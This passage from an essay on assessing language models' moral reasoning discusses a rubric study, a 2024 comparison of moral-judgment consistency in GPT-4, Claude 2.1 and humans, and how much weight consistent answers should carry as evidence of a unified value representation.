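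This is good evidence that the earlier scores understated what models know about moral considerations. But a model with 3 billion parameters covered 81 per cent of the human content, nearly as much as the leading models. This suggests that listing considerations is fairly easy, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a rubric is a different task from organising an argument. A model could also have learned which considerations to list from philosophers' writing, so the result does not solve the facsimile problem.

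Even people would not pass every test for a single representation of value. MINT Lab's review reports a 2024 study that measured both agreement with general moral statements and judgments of particular wrongs. If one representation governed both, each should predict the other well. In GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, one set of answers explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in the other. In people, it explained 17 to 38 per cent, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

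The same rule of inference should apply to people and models, but the probabilities can differ. Suppose a ten-year-old who has never heard of a trolley problem judges a long series of them consistently. She has had little chance to learn the accepted answers, so the probability that she would be consistent without a shared representation might be 0.3 instead of 0.6, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 3. Even so, she might have two systems, such as one that weighs harms and another that reacts against intended harm, and a single utility function could still describe her choices. A philosophy student who has read all the famous cases is more like the language model, so her consistency on those cases should count for less than the child's.
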